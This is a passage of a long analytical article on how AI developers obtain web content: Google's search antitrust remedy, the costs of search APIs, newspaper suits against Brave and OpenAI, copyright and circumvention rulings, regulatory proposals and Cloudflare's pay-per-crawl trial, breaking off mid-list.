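If Google had supplied OpenAI, it would have improved the product most likely to replace its own. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, against 7% for Google's Gemini. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

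But Google did supply Meta, whose AI assistant launched in 2024 with results from both Google and Bing. Google estimated that in March 2025 Meta's assistant was handling more than 200 million queries a day, and the Gemini app about 140 million. So Google was willing to help a large chatbot rival. It may have refused OpenAI because it thought ChatGPT was a greater threat to search itself, or because it got something from Meta that OpenAI couldn't offer.

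In its best-known arrangement with Apple, Google shares its advertising revenue in return for being Safari's default search engine, which sends Apple's users to Google. An AI developer would instead pay Google to bring search results into its own product. Mehta has now barred Google from making default-search contracts exclusive, and the ban extends to Gemini on Apple's devices.

### Who can use the court's remedy

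In September 2025, to remedy Google's monopoly, Mehta ordered the company to share some data with competitors and supply them with search results, so its refusal of OpenAI may not be final. The judgment lasts six years. Chatbots had barely come up at the first trial, but by the second they were the most promising challengers to Google, and Mehta wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over to AI.

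Only a "Qualified Competitor" gets either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Mehta issued that December with the final judgment, sets out the conditions. A company must:

- meet data security standards and agree to regular security and privacy audits
- pose no risk to US national security
- show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search advertising.

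The Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide who qualifies, after consulting a technical committee. Google had wanted the court to decide.

Google did win its argument that companies should have to prove every year that they qualify. It warned that a company might promise to build a search engine, drop the plan and go on collecting Google's data, or sell Google's results under its own name. The government called yearly checks "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to investigate when it suspected a problem. Mehta sided with Google because by the time anyone noticed a problem, the company would already have the data. He added that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble recertifying.

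That remark helps OpenAI, which is building an index, more than it helps a developer that wants Google's results only for grounding and has no plans to run a search engine. Mehta could reasonably question whether such a company qualifies, because his own rulings support both answers.

It helps the developer that the judge deliberately changed "compete in" to "compete in or with", so that a chatbot could count as a competitor without being a search engine. He also found that chatbots grounded in search do a similar job to search engines. His definition of an AI product covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics, which describes ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot well.

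But the judge ordered Google to supply results so that competitors could offer a good product "while they develop their own search technologies and capacity." A developer that intends to rent results forever isn't developing its own search technology, and it looks a lot like the reseller that Google warned about. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer is investing in search probably qualifies under this wording. A company that builds a legal research tool, for example, and wants cheap search results to ground its answers would have a much weaker case.

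### What Google has to share

The order covers data about Google's index, data about its users, and live search results.

A Qualified Competitor gets a one-time copy of the list of page addresses in Google's index, with a few facts about each page, such as when Google first found it, when Google last crawled it and how likely it is to be spam. The list is useful because most of the web is junk or duplicates, and Google has already worked out which pages are worth keeping. But it doesn't include the text of the pages, so the competitor has to crawl them itself, and the list won't help it get articles from a newspaper that blocks its crawler.

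The user data comes from two of Google's ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed, which draw on records of what people searched for and how they responded to the results. Small search engines can't gather this kind of data themselves, which is central to the problem Mehta identified. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data. Mehta also made the other datasets narrower than the government had requested, to match the harm that the illegal contracts had done.

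Live results come through *syndication*, in which one search engine supplies results for another company to use in its product. Google must offer this for five years, largely on ordinary commercial terms in line with its existing syndication contracts. Syndication is the part of the remedy closest to what OpenAI asked for in 2024. Google can't refuse a qualified company, but the company still has to pay. When the five years end, a competitor that hasn't built its own index will again need Google's agreement to get live results, as OpenAI did in 2024.

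Mehta rejected many of the government's other proposals. He let Google keep its Chrome browser and refused to include a possible later sale of Android in his order. He also let Google keep paying Apple and others for default placement, as long as the contracts aren't exclusive, because he thought a ban could cripple some of the companies that receive the money.

The government also wanted to give websites more choice about how Google uses their content. Mehta rejected the proposal because it had nothing to do with the contracts that broke the law. For newspapers, it may have been the most important part of the case. The remedy gives Google's competitors better access to the web but lets Google keep using one crawler for both search and AI answers.

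### Objections to the remedy and the appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing and syndication during the appeal, according to PPC Land's *Google appeals DOJ search ruling, asks to pause data sharing remedies* (2026). Google argues that sharing would put its users' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products.

The privacy objection has some merit, since people type very personal things into search boxes, and Mehta took it seriously enough to require audits. The second objection applies better to syndication than to data. A company with a steady supply of Google results has less reason to build its own index, but a list of web addresses is useful only to a company that is building one.

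Google's broader argument is that it did nothing wrong. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its claim that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." If the appeals court agrees that Google won its position fairly, Google will no longer have a duty to share. Mehta had agreed that Google built the industry's best search engine through good engineering and shrewd decisions, but he found that the exclusive contracts had contributed significantly to maintaining its monopoly.

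The government thinks the remedy is too weak and is asking an appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the government in a brief described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. Their main concern is these payments, which they believe are how Google entrenched its monopoly. If Google remains the default almost everywhere, a competitor with better data may still not get the users it needs to keep improving.

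The data alone may also not be enough. The web changes constantly, so a one-time list of addresses starts going out of date the day it arrives. A competitor gets only some of Google's user data and none of the decades of engineering that Google can combine with it. The remedy will probably be most useful to companies that already have a working search engine and a lot of users. Microsoft fits that description and OpenAI is getting closer, but a start-up would still have most of the work ahead of it.

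The two sides are meanwhile arguing over how to carry out the order. In October 2026 Google told the district court that enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides had asked the appeals court to prioritize the case and hear it as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, was still marked "oral argument not yet scheduled".

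### What it costs to rent an index

Developers that can't wait for the courts can buy search results commercially, though they now have fewer options. Until August 2025, any developer could sign up for Microsoft's Bing Search API and use Bing's results with any model. Microsoft then closed that service and directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, which it listed at $35 per 1,000 searches. The replacement passes the results to a model inside Microsoft's cloud platform, and the customer gets the model's answer with links but not the underlying results. OpenAI still names Bing as a possible supplier for its business accounts, so the largest customers seem to have separate contracts.

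Google sells a similar grounding service, which lets developers using Gemini 3 have the model search Google for $14 per 1,000 searches. The service works only with Google's models, so a company can't use it to ground its own model.

Brave charges $5 per 1,000 searches and lets customers use the results with any model. Some of its plans include "storage rights", which let customers keep the results. The low price and loose conditions make Brave an obvious supplier for AI companies without their own index. In its complaint, Brave names Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and You.com as customers.

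Suppose a chatbot runs 100 million searches a day, or one for every twelve queries that ChatGPT was handling in March 2025. At Brave's listed price, that costs:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 = $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year.

| Service | Listed price per 1,000 searches | 100 million searches a day, for a year | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Search API | $5 | $183 million | Links and page text, for any model |
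| Anthropic's web search tool | $10 | $365 million | Search inside Claude |
| Google grounding, Gemini 3 | $14 | $511 million | Search inside Gemini |
| Grounding with Bing Search | $35 | $1.28 billion | Search inside Microsoft's cloud platform |

News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth $50 million a year. At Brave's price, a very busy chatbot could search the whole web for less than four times that amount.

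Large customers probably pay less than the listed price. In February 2026 Brave announced that it was handling "billions of weekly API calls". Two billion calls a week at $5 per 1,000 would bring in more than $500 million a year, but Brave's total revenue in 2025 was about $100 million, according to figures its opponents cite in court. Rapid growth and the free searches Brave offers to many users could explain some of the difference, and discounts for the biggest buyers seem likely to explain much of the rest. The $183 million is therefore best read as an upper limit for a customer of that size.

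Brave also announced that it supplies most of the top ten language models with live search data and that some of them use no other search index. That makes the lawsuits against Brave a problem for much of the AI industry.

### News Corp and Brave

Brave's prices are low partly because it pays nothing to the sites in its index. News Corp objected in a letter on 27 February 2025, which told Brave to stop copying News Corp's articles and selling them to AI companies, and gave it 14 days to respond. Thirteen days later Brave sued, asking a California court to declare its business legal. Brave also seems to have removed News Corp's sites from its search results.

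The companies put the lawsuit aside in June 2025 to negotiate. After nearly a year of talks, News Corp believed the two sides had reached a deal, but Brave withdrew and sued again in May 2026. The News Corp subsidiaries that publish The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post countersued in July. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that they want an order against Brave and damages of up to $150,000 per infringement.

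In its *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), News Corp accepts ordinary search engines, which it says let sites block their crawlers and show about 50 words of a page beside a link that may bring the publisher a reader. It objects to the more expensive version of Brave's API, which Brave sold to AI companies as "Data for AI". Before March 2025, that version returned up to five excerpts per result, each about 150 to 260 words long. Together, these could contain an entire news story, and News Corp gives the example of a New York Post article that came back almost complete.

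In News Corp's view, Brave was therefore selling journalism to companies that might otherwise have paid News Corp for it. News Corp's lawyers cite its deals with OpenAI and Meta as proof that such a market exists. US courts consider harm to the market for the original when they decide whether copying is fair use, so the contracts discussed in the previous section are useful to publishers as evidence as well as for the fees.

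The argument is a little circular, since a publisher loses a licence fee only if the buyer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. But it is stronger against Brave than it would be against most AI developers, because Brave sells the text on as well as using it.

Brave describes its product very differently. In its 2025 complaint, it says that its snippets have a maximum of 300 characters and contain less than 1% of the page on average, and that its results never include full text. Those figures fit the results page a person sees in a browser but are hard to reconcile with excerpts of 260 words, so the two sides may well be describing different products.

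### The November 2026 lawsuits

On 2 November 2026, The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. Hours later, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed a joint suit against Brave. The two complaints share a lawyer and much of their wording. Both include a comparison of Brave to a burglar who also works as a "fence", a dealer in stolen goods.

*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when the Times tested Brave's API, it returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one Times article. Brave's listed price is half a cent per search. The other newspapers suing Brave say its own AI included over 1,200 words of one Chicago Tribune story in an answer.

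The newspapers picked these individual articles, so they don't show how often Brave returns a whole story. But even one accurate test would contradict Brave's claim that it never does, at least for the current product. Brave made that claim in March 2025, before it launched a new version of the API for AI grounding that August.

Both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as buyers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. The newspapers haven't sued any of these companies in these cases, though their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, said that "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate." The newspapers also cite a blog post in which Brave said that Anthropic had trained its Claude 2 model with the API, which suggests that at least one customer used it for more than answering questions.

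The newspapers also say they can't keep Brave out. They can't single it out in a robots.txt file because Brave has never published its crawler's name. Brave says it crawls only pages that Google's crawler may visit, so a newspaper that wants to block Brave has to block Google as well (Novaknown, *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies*, 2026). Hardly any newspaper can do without the readers Google sends. In effect, Brave gets the access that newspapers give Google because of its market position, but sends them far fewer readers.

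Two of the claims concern Brave's browser more than its index. The newspapers accuse Brave of helping readers get around paywalls and of blocking the papers' advertisements while selling its own. The advertising claim doesn't depend on copying, so it could survive even if Brave wins the argument about search.

### Brave's defence

Brave had not answered the November lawsuits in court when Rijo wrote about them the next day, but it has argued since 2023 that it does what search engines do. Every search engine has to copy pages to build an index, and courts have long allowed it. Brave argues that it uses the articles for a new purpose, takes only as much as a query requires, and links to the source. The articles are also largely factual, and copyright protects facts less than fiction. On this view, it makes no legal difference whether a person or a chatbot sends the query.

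In July 2023, a journalist asked Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, what rights the company's customers were buying. He said they were "not rights to content, copyrighted or not", but rights to the output of the API. That distinction is hard to see if the output is 99.7% of an article rather than a list of links.

In the leading precedent, a federal appeals court in 2015 allowed Google to scan millions of books for a searchable database. Novaknown points out that Google's database showed people short snippets, while Brave returned nearly the whole article. The ruling helps Brave defend the copying that builds its index, but is much less useful for defending what Brave sends to customers.

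Brave's best argument may be about competition. The company warns that if publishers can demand payment for indexing, only Google and Microsoft will be able to afford a search engine, and AI companies without an index will have to rent one from their largest rivals. Microsoft has already closed its cheaper API, and Google turned OpenAI down, so the warning is plausible. But News Corp isn't asking to be paid for ordinary indexing. A court could let Brave keep its index but limit how much of each article it sells, which would preserve the market for short excerpts.

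AI developers would then get less text from each search. To get the full article, they would have to fetch it themselves, which the publisher can block, or buy it. A broad ruling of that kind could also affect Google and Microsoft, whose grounding services also rely on copied pages, though both companies can more easily afford licences.

The Daily News, the Tribune and the Sentinel together list more than 32,500 registered newspaper issues. If a court counted each issue as one work and awarded the maximum of $150,000 for each, Brave would owe nearly $5 billion, almost 50 times its reported revenue for 2025. Courts seldom award close to the maximum across so many works, but even a small fraction of that sum could put Brave out of business or force it to settle. Any damages from the Times's own claim, which covers more than 10 million works, would be added to this total.

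## Lawsuits and regulators: what developers may take without a deal

An AI developer has reason to pay for content only if taking it for free would be illegal, risky or technically difficult. If US courts let developers copy any public page, News Corp could still sell them paywalled articles and a fast feed, but they would no longer need to pay to avoid being sued for copying its public pages.

No US statute settles whether a developer may train on copyrighted text without permission. Judges decide case by case under fair use, weighing four factors:

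1. the purpose of the copying, and above all whether it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original
2. the nature of the original, since facts get less protection than fiction
3. how much the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the original.

The AI cases have mostly turned on the first and the fourth.

### Three rulings on training

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over the books used to train Claude. He called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes" and held that training on the books was fair use. He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but that downloading millions of others from pirate libraries and keeping them was not fair use.

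Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and a judge had approved the settlement by July 2026. Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was legal, so the $3,000 is closer to a price for piracy than to a going rate for training text, though people sometimes treat it as the latter. For websites, this means a court may object to how a developer got its copy even if it accepts how the developer used it.

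Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case brought by authors. He thought that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books, a harm he called *market dilution*, and that this would often make training illegal. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of this harm. Chhabria also suggested that news articles might be more vulnerable to such competition than other works, and newspapers now quote that remark.

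Neither judge would count the licence fee that Anthropic or Meta might have paid as harm to the authors, because both considered that argument circular. Both rulings therefore count against publishers who cite their own AI deals as evidence. But both judges sit in California, and an older precedent from the federal appeals court in New York helps publishers. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), that court counted lost licence fees as harm when an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles, because a working system for licensing photocopies already existed.

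The third ruling went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for legal research. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and had set out to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched.

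Both sides of the copyright debate say the ruling matters well beyond legal research. Madigan (2026) takes the rights holders' view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes so readily, since a point of law can be stated in only a limited number of ways.

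Ross's system only found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing new, so it is a poor match for ChatGPT, and the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Their emphasis on competition applies more readily to other AI developers. A developer that trains on a newspaper to build a general-purpose model looks like Anthropic in *Bartz*, while one that does so to build a news service looks more like Ross. The newspapers suing OpenAI say that it trained on their work to build a news service.

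### The news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, along with cases brought by the Daily News group, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting. On 4 September 2026 all the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision on the main questions without a trial. He has not ruled. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that he was expected to decide in the following months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

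OpenAI argues that its models take facts and patterns of language from articles during training and almost never repeat the articles themselves. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying from the articles in dispute. The publishers' experts tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public can't use. They got partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works, with an average of less than 4.4% of each one's text.

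These figures come from one side's brief, but the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates in ordinary conversations. The figures are good evidence that people don't use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free, but they don't address the publishers' main complaint, that a reader who gets the facts from ChatGPT has no need to visit the newspaper, even if the wording differs.

OpenAI answers first that nobody owns facts, so a newspaper has no legal claim to readers it loses because someone else reported them. Its second answer is that no such harm has occurred. An economist it hired, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case also date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981, so few readers would cancel a subscription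 because a chatbot knows what those articles reported.

The publishers reply that OpenAI must prove there was no harm, including to markets that might still develop. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes their evidence, much of which is redacted in the public version. Microsoft's records show that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. The publishers also take up Chhabria's idea of dilution, calculating that a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's listed prices. Imitation news would therefore be cheap to produce in bulk, but this isn't evidence that readers prefer it to the Times.

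PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers made a further point about the first factor in their October reply. They say the developers' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to work in general. If so, copying the articles is harder to justify, but newspapers' archives may also be worth less as training text than their owners hope.

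Some of OpenAI's training text came from a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which a research consortium distributes under a licence for non-commercial language research and teaching. This is the closest parallel in the news case to Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries, although breaking the terms of a research licence is much less serious.

The amount at stake depends heavily on a dull question about counting. US law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work whose owner registered it in time. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles, and the publishers want Stein to count each article as a work. If OpenAI lost on all of them, the minimum would be:

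6,030,928 × $750 ≈ $4.5 billion.

If each daily issue counted as one work, the same articles would make up about 35,000 works, and the total would be less than $30 million. The actual total when counting by article could be much lower than estimated, since OpenAI disputes how many articles it used, and the Times is asking for summary judgment only on close matches. In a close match, the developers' copy contains at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. Still, a reported $50 million a year for News Corp looks cheap compared with a risk of billions, but not compared with a risk of $30 million.

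On 3 September the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The court then received dozens of outside briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the developers and eight for neither. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein eventually accepted 56.

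Much of the disagreement is about whether licensing is practical. Publishing associations told Stein that it is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". One of them, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells collective licences, so it has experience of licensing and a commercial interest in it. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. He adds that a contract which provides access or avoids a lawsuit doesn't prove that a market for training rights exists. Many of the deals publishers have signed are contracts of this kind.

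### Why retrieval is harder to defend

A developer could win a lawsuit over training and still have to pay for retrieval. A chatbot that fetches this morning's article and answers from it uses the article for much the same purpose as a reader would, while the news still has commercial value. The US Copyright Office found in a May 2025 report that retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative.

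The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, has also asked Stein to distinguish training from retrieval. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, says its brief accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Wikipedia's licence requires reusers to give credit and share the result on the same terms, and developers can ignore those conditions if retrieval is fair use. Wikimedia isn't asking for limits on scraping itself, because it thinks copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" under copyright law. OpenAI left Wikimedia out when it published excerpts from 20 supportive filings on 30 October, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

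OpenAI defends retrieval on the same ground as training. It argues that ChatGPT reads a page, extracts the facts and writes its own answer with a link, and compares this to Google's searchable database of scanned books. It also says that in more than 96% of the instances the publishers complain about, ChatGPT received only a short snippet from Bing and never requested the page.

The argument is strongest for answers to questions such as when a museum opens, and weaker for an answer that follows a long investigation point by point. In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss claims that the AI company Cohere had infringed publishers' copyright with detailed summaries of their articles. OpenAI, however, can point to Stein's earlier ruling that two works aren't legally similar if all they share is facts. Which position applies probably depends on how much of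 an article's structure and wording the answer keeps, and courts would have to judge that answer by answer.

OpenAI's fallback argument is that the publishers gave permission by doing nothing. In March 2023 it announced the name of its browsing robot, ChatGPT-User, and said that the robot would obey robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block the robot. OpenAI argues that it had an *implied licence* for anything it copied in the meantime, relying on a 2006 case in which a court accepted that defence for Google's stored copies of web pages. The publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they made their objection clear through their terms of use, blocking and lawsuits.

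Even if this defence succeeds, it covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the robot. It also relies on a promise to obey robots.txt that OpenAI withdrew for ChatGPT-User in December 2025. A site's silence is poor evidence of consent when it has no reliable way to refuse.

In their own motion, the publishers seek a ruling on retrieval only against Microsoft, because their request for sanctions against OpenAI is unresolved. But OpenAI has asked for judgment on its browsing tool, so Stein may address that tool anyway.

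### Getting past a technical barrier

Sites have another legal claim that doesn't depend on fair use in the same way. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue, even without owning the copyright, which matters to Reddit because its users own their posts.

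A robots.txt file doesn't qualify as such a measure. In an *Opinion and Order* (2025), Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt instructions to crawlers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that he found Ziff Davis had not shown that these instructions were a technological measure designed to stop unauthorised access. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A site that wants this law's protection therefore has to use a measure that actually blocks access.

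In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data suppliers, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit says the suppliers took its posts from Google's results pages after getting past Google's defences against automated queries, and that Perplexity was a willing customer. As a test, Reddit created a post that only Google's crawler could find, and says the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Perplexity says it doesn't train models on Reddit's posts and called the suit a show of force in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI.

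Tobitt reports that the judge has since refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Perplexity conspired to bypass access controls. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Reddit still has to prove them. But the decision means that an AI company may have to defend a lawsuit even if it bought the data from someone else.

Google itself sued SerpApi in December 2025, making a similar claim about the same defences. SerpApi replies that it collects only what anyone can see in a browser without logging in, and that Google built its own business by crawling other people's pages. The main question is whether a filter that blocks robots but admits people "controls access" to an otherwise public page. The filter does more than a posted notice would, since it stops most robots, but unlike a lock, it lets in anyone with a browser.

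If Google wins, developers that it refuses to supply would find it much harder to buy its results second-hand, unless the court's antitrust remedy entitles them to those results. News sites would gain too, because they could then legally enforce filters like the ones Cloudflare sells. Some of the harm would fall on researchers and archivists, who also collect public pages with software and can rarely afford a licence.

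### Google's combined search and AI crawling

All of these lawsuits depend on the premise that a site can refuse. A site that refuses Google may lose its place in search, because the same crawler also feeds AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results. A separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, lets sites keep their text out of training and grounding for the Gemini chatbot, but it doesn't apply to AI features in search. To keep its text out of the summaries, a site must either use a "nosnippet" instruction, which also removes the description under its ordinary link, or block the crawler, which removes the site from Google's results.

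Publishers argue that this lets Google use content for free that OpenAI has to pay for. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in Washington in September 2025. It says that Google uses its search monopoly to force publishers to supply text for AI answers, which then keep readers from clicking through to their sites. According to Penske, about a fifth of the Google searches that link to its sites show an AI Overview, and its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Penske is suing under competition law, so it can win without showing that the summaries infringe copyright. But it will have to show that Google's conduct reduced its income, which could have fallen for other reasons.

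Google replies that AI Overviews are part of search, as snippets were before them. It says they lead people to search more and send visitors to a wider range of sites, and it called Penske's claims meritless. AI Overviews are part of the search product, and no search engine could work if each site set terms for every feature. But that doesn't explain why a site that declines to be summarized should also lose its ordinary snippet, which looks like Google's choice rather than a technical necessity.

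Regulators have taken up the same complaint. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct. In January 2026, the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews, and out of training for AI models beyond search, while staying in ordinary results. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in AI answers. Google responded that it was exploring a control to let sites opt out of AI features in search.

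The CMA's proposal did not require Google to pay, and it let Google keep using a single crawler for search and AI. Cloudflare objected to the single crawler, arguing that publishers would have to trust Google to honour their preferences after it had collected their pages, whereas they could block a separate AI crawler. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, but it is right that publishers can't see what happens inside Google. The CMA thought a control over how Google uses content could achieve much the same result as a separate crawler at a lower cost.

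In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google abused its dominance by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse and still appear in search. It is also looking at Google's use of YouTube videos for training. Google said the complaint risked stifling innovation in a market "more competitive than ever". The investigation has no legal deadline, and Commission cases against Google have tended to last for years.

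Even being free to leave AI Overviews might not give a typical publisher much bargaining power. If one newspaper opts out, Google can summarise the same event from another paper's coverage, and the newspaper that opted out loses its link in the summary. Publishers with exclusive information are in a better position, as are publishers that act together, if competition law lets them.

### Five proposals for new rules

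Governments could pass laws to settle questions that the courts are deciding slowly. Proposals differ on who has to act first and who sets the price.

**A broad exception** would let developers copy anything they can lawfully access, for commercial purposes as well as research. OpenAI told the UK government that such an exception was needed to drive innovation and investment. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it warned that the US would lose the AI race to China if American companies lacked access to data that Chinese companies had. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, calls this kind of argument lobbying disguised as national security policy.

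The consultancy Public First estimated that requiring licences for all copyrighted content could cost the UK economy £220 billion in lost growth by 2035, compared with a broad exception. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, however, concluded in March 2026 that weakening copyright to attract AI companies would be "a very poor bet". It pointed out that the creative industries contributed £124 billion to the economy in 2023, while the AI sector contributed £12 billion in 2024.

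Neither number is much help in deciding the question. The first depends on how much AI work would leave the country, and a British firm can already use a model trained in the US. The second compares the size of two industries, but the relevant figure is how much each would gain or lose from the rule. The UK government admitted the same month that its evidence was "limited and uncertain". An exception would be simplest for developers and best for small ones, which can't afford a team of lawyers, but publishers would have only speed, convenience and paywalled text left to sell.

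An opt-out system allows copying unless the owner objects. EU law has worked this way since a 2019 directive, which lets owners reserve their rights by machine-readable means. The UK government favoured a similar system until protests from writers, musicians and publishers led it to drop the idea in March 2026. The system appeals because it keeps most of the web available while still letting owners refuse or ask for money.

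The drawback of an opt-out is that the owner has to know about the crawler and object in the right format before it visits. An objection on a newspaper's own site also does nothing about copies of its articles elsewhere. In a study for the European Parliament, the law professor Nicola Lucchi (2025) found a mismatch between the EU's rules, which lawmakers wrote with data analysis in mind, and the way developers train generative models. Lucchi called for standardised opt-outs, more transparency about training data and fair licensing. A common "no AI training" signal would meet the need for a standardised opt-out, provided that developers obey it.

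**Consent before training** puts the burden on developers to get permission. The Lords committee wanted a "licensing-first" system, backed by a duty on developers to disclose what they train on. Disclosure is probably the more important half, because an owner who doesn't know about the copying can't demand a licence or sue. Publishers like the principle, and the deals already signed show that developers can license large collections, but not that anyone can license millions of blogs, forums and small sites. The law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that requiring those licences would in effect forbid the use, and nobody would get paid. The requirement could also favour Google and Meta, which have huge stores of their own users' material and enough money to buy the rest.

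**A statutory licence** would let developers use any content they had lawful access to without negotiating. Owners couldn't refuse, and a public body would set the rate. A committee appointed by the Indian government proposed this in December 2025, with royalties based on a share of developers' revenue and a central organisation to collect and distribute them. Small publishers would receive some payment without hiring a lawyer, and a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing.

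Publishers with unusually valuable content would lose the most under this system, because they could no longer hold out for a better price. The official rate could easily be wrong, since the private deals that might guide it are mostly secret. Dividing the money would also be difficult, because nobody can measure how much a given article contributed to a model. Payment per page or per word would reward sites for producing a lot of text, which AI has made cheap to do. India's technology industry association dissented from the proposal and asked instead for an exception with an opt-out.

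**A bargaining code** requires the parties to negotiate a price and sends them to an arbitrator if they can't agree. Australia passed one in 2021 to make Google and Facebook pay for news, and Canada followed with a similar law in 2023. These laws directly address the imbalance of power between platforms and publishers. They have also brought publishers money, including the C$100 million a year that Google agreed to pay in Canada.

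Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so publishers there lost visitors as well as the fee. An AI developer could do the same by leaving a country's newspapers out of its chatbot's searches. It would lose more than Meta did if users expect the chatbot to answer questions about current events, but the threat would still be credible against any publisher whose stories are available elsewhere. A code that covers only retrieval also can't get publishers paid for articles already used to train a model.

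## Trials of paid crawling and collective licences

Statutory licences and bargaining codes require legislation, but several companies have already built ways for sites to charge AI developers. They hope developers will pay if paying is easier than getting round a block. Some companies charge for each page a crawler fetches, while others sell one licence covering thousands of sites and divide the money among them.

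### How a crawler buys a page

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl trial relies on HTTP, the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to request pages. A server answers every HTTP request with a three-digit code, such as 200 when it sends the page or 404 when it can't find it. The trial revives code 402, "payment required", which hardly anyone had used for decades (Cloudflare, *Introducing pay per crawl*, 2025).

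A sale works like this:

1. The crawler requests a page and identifies its operator.
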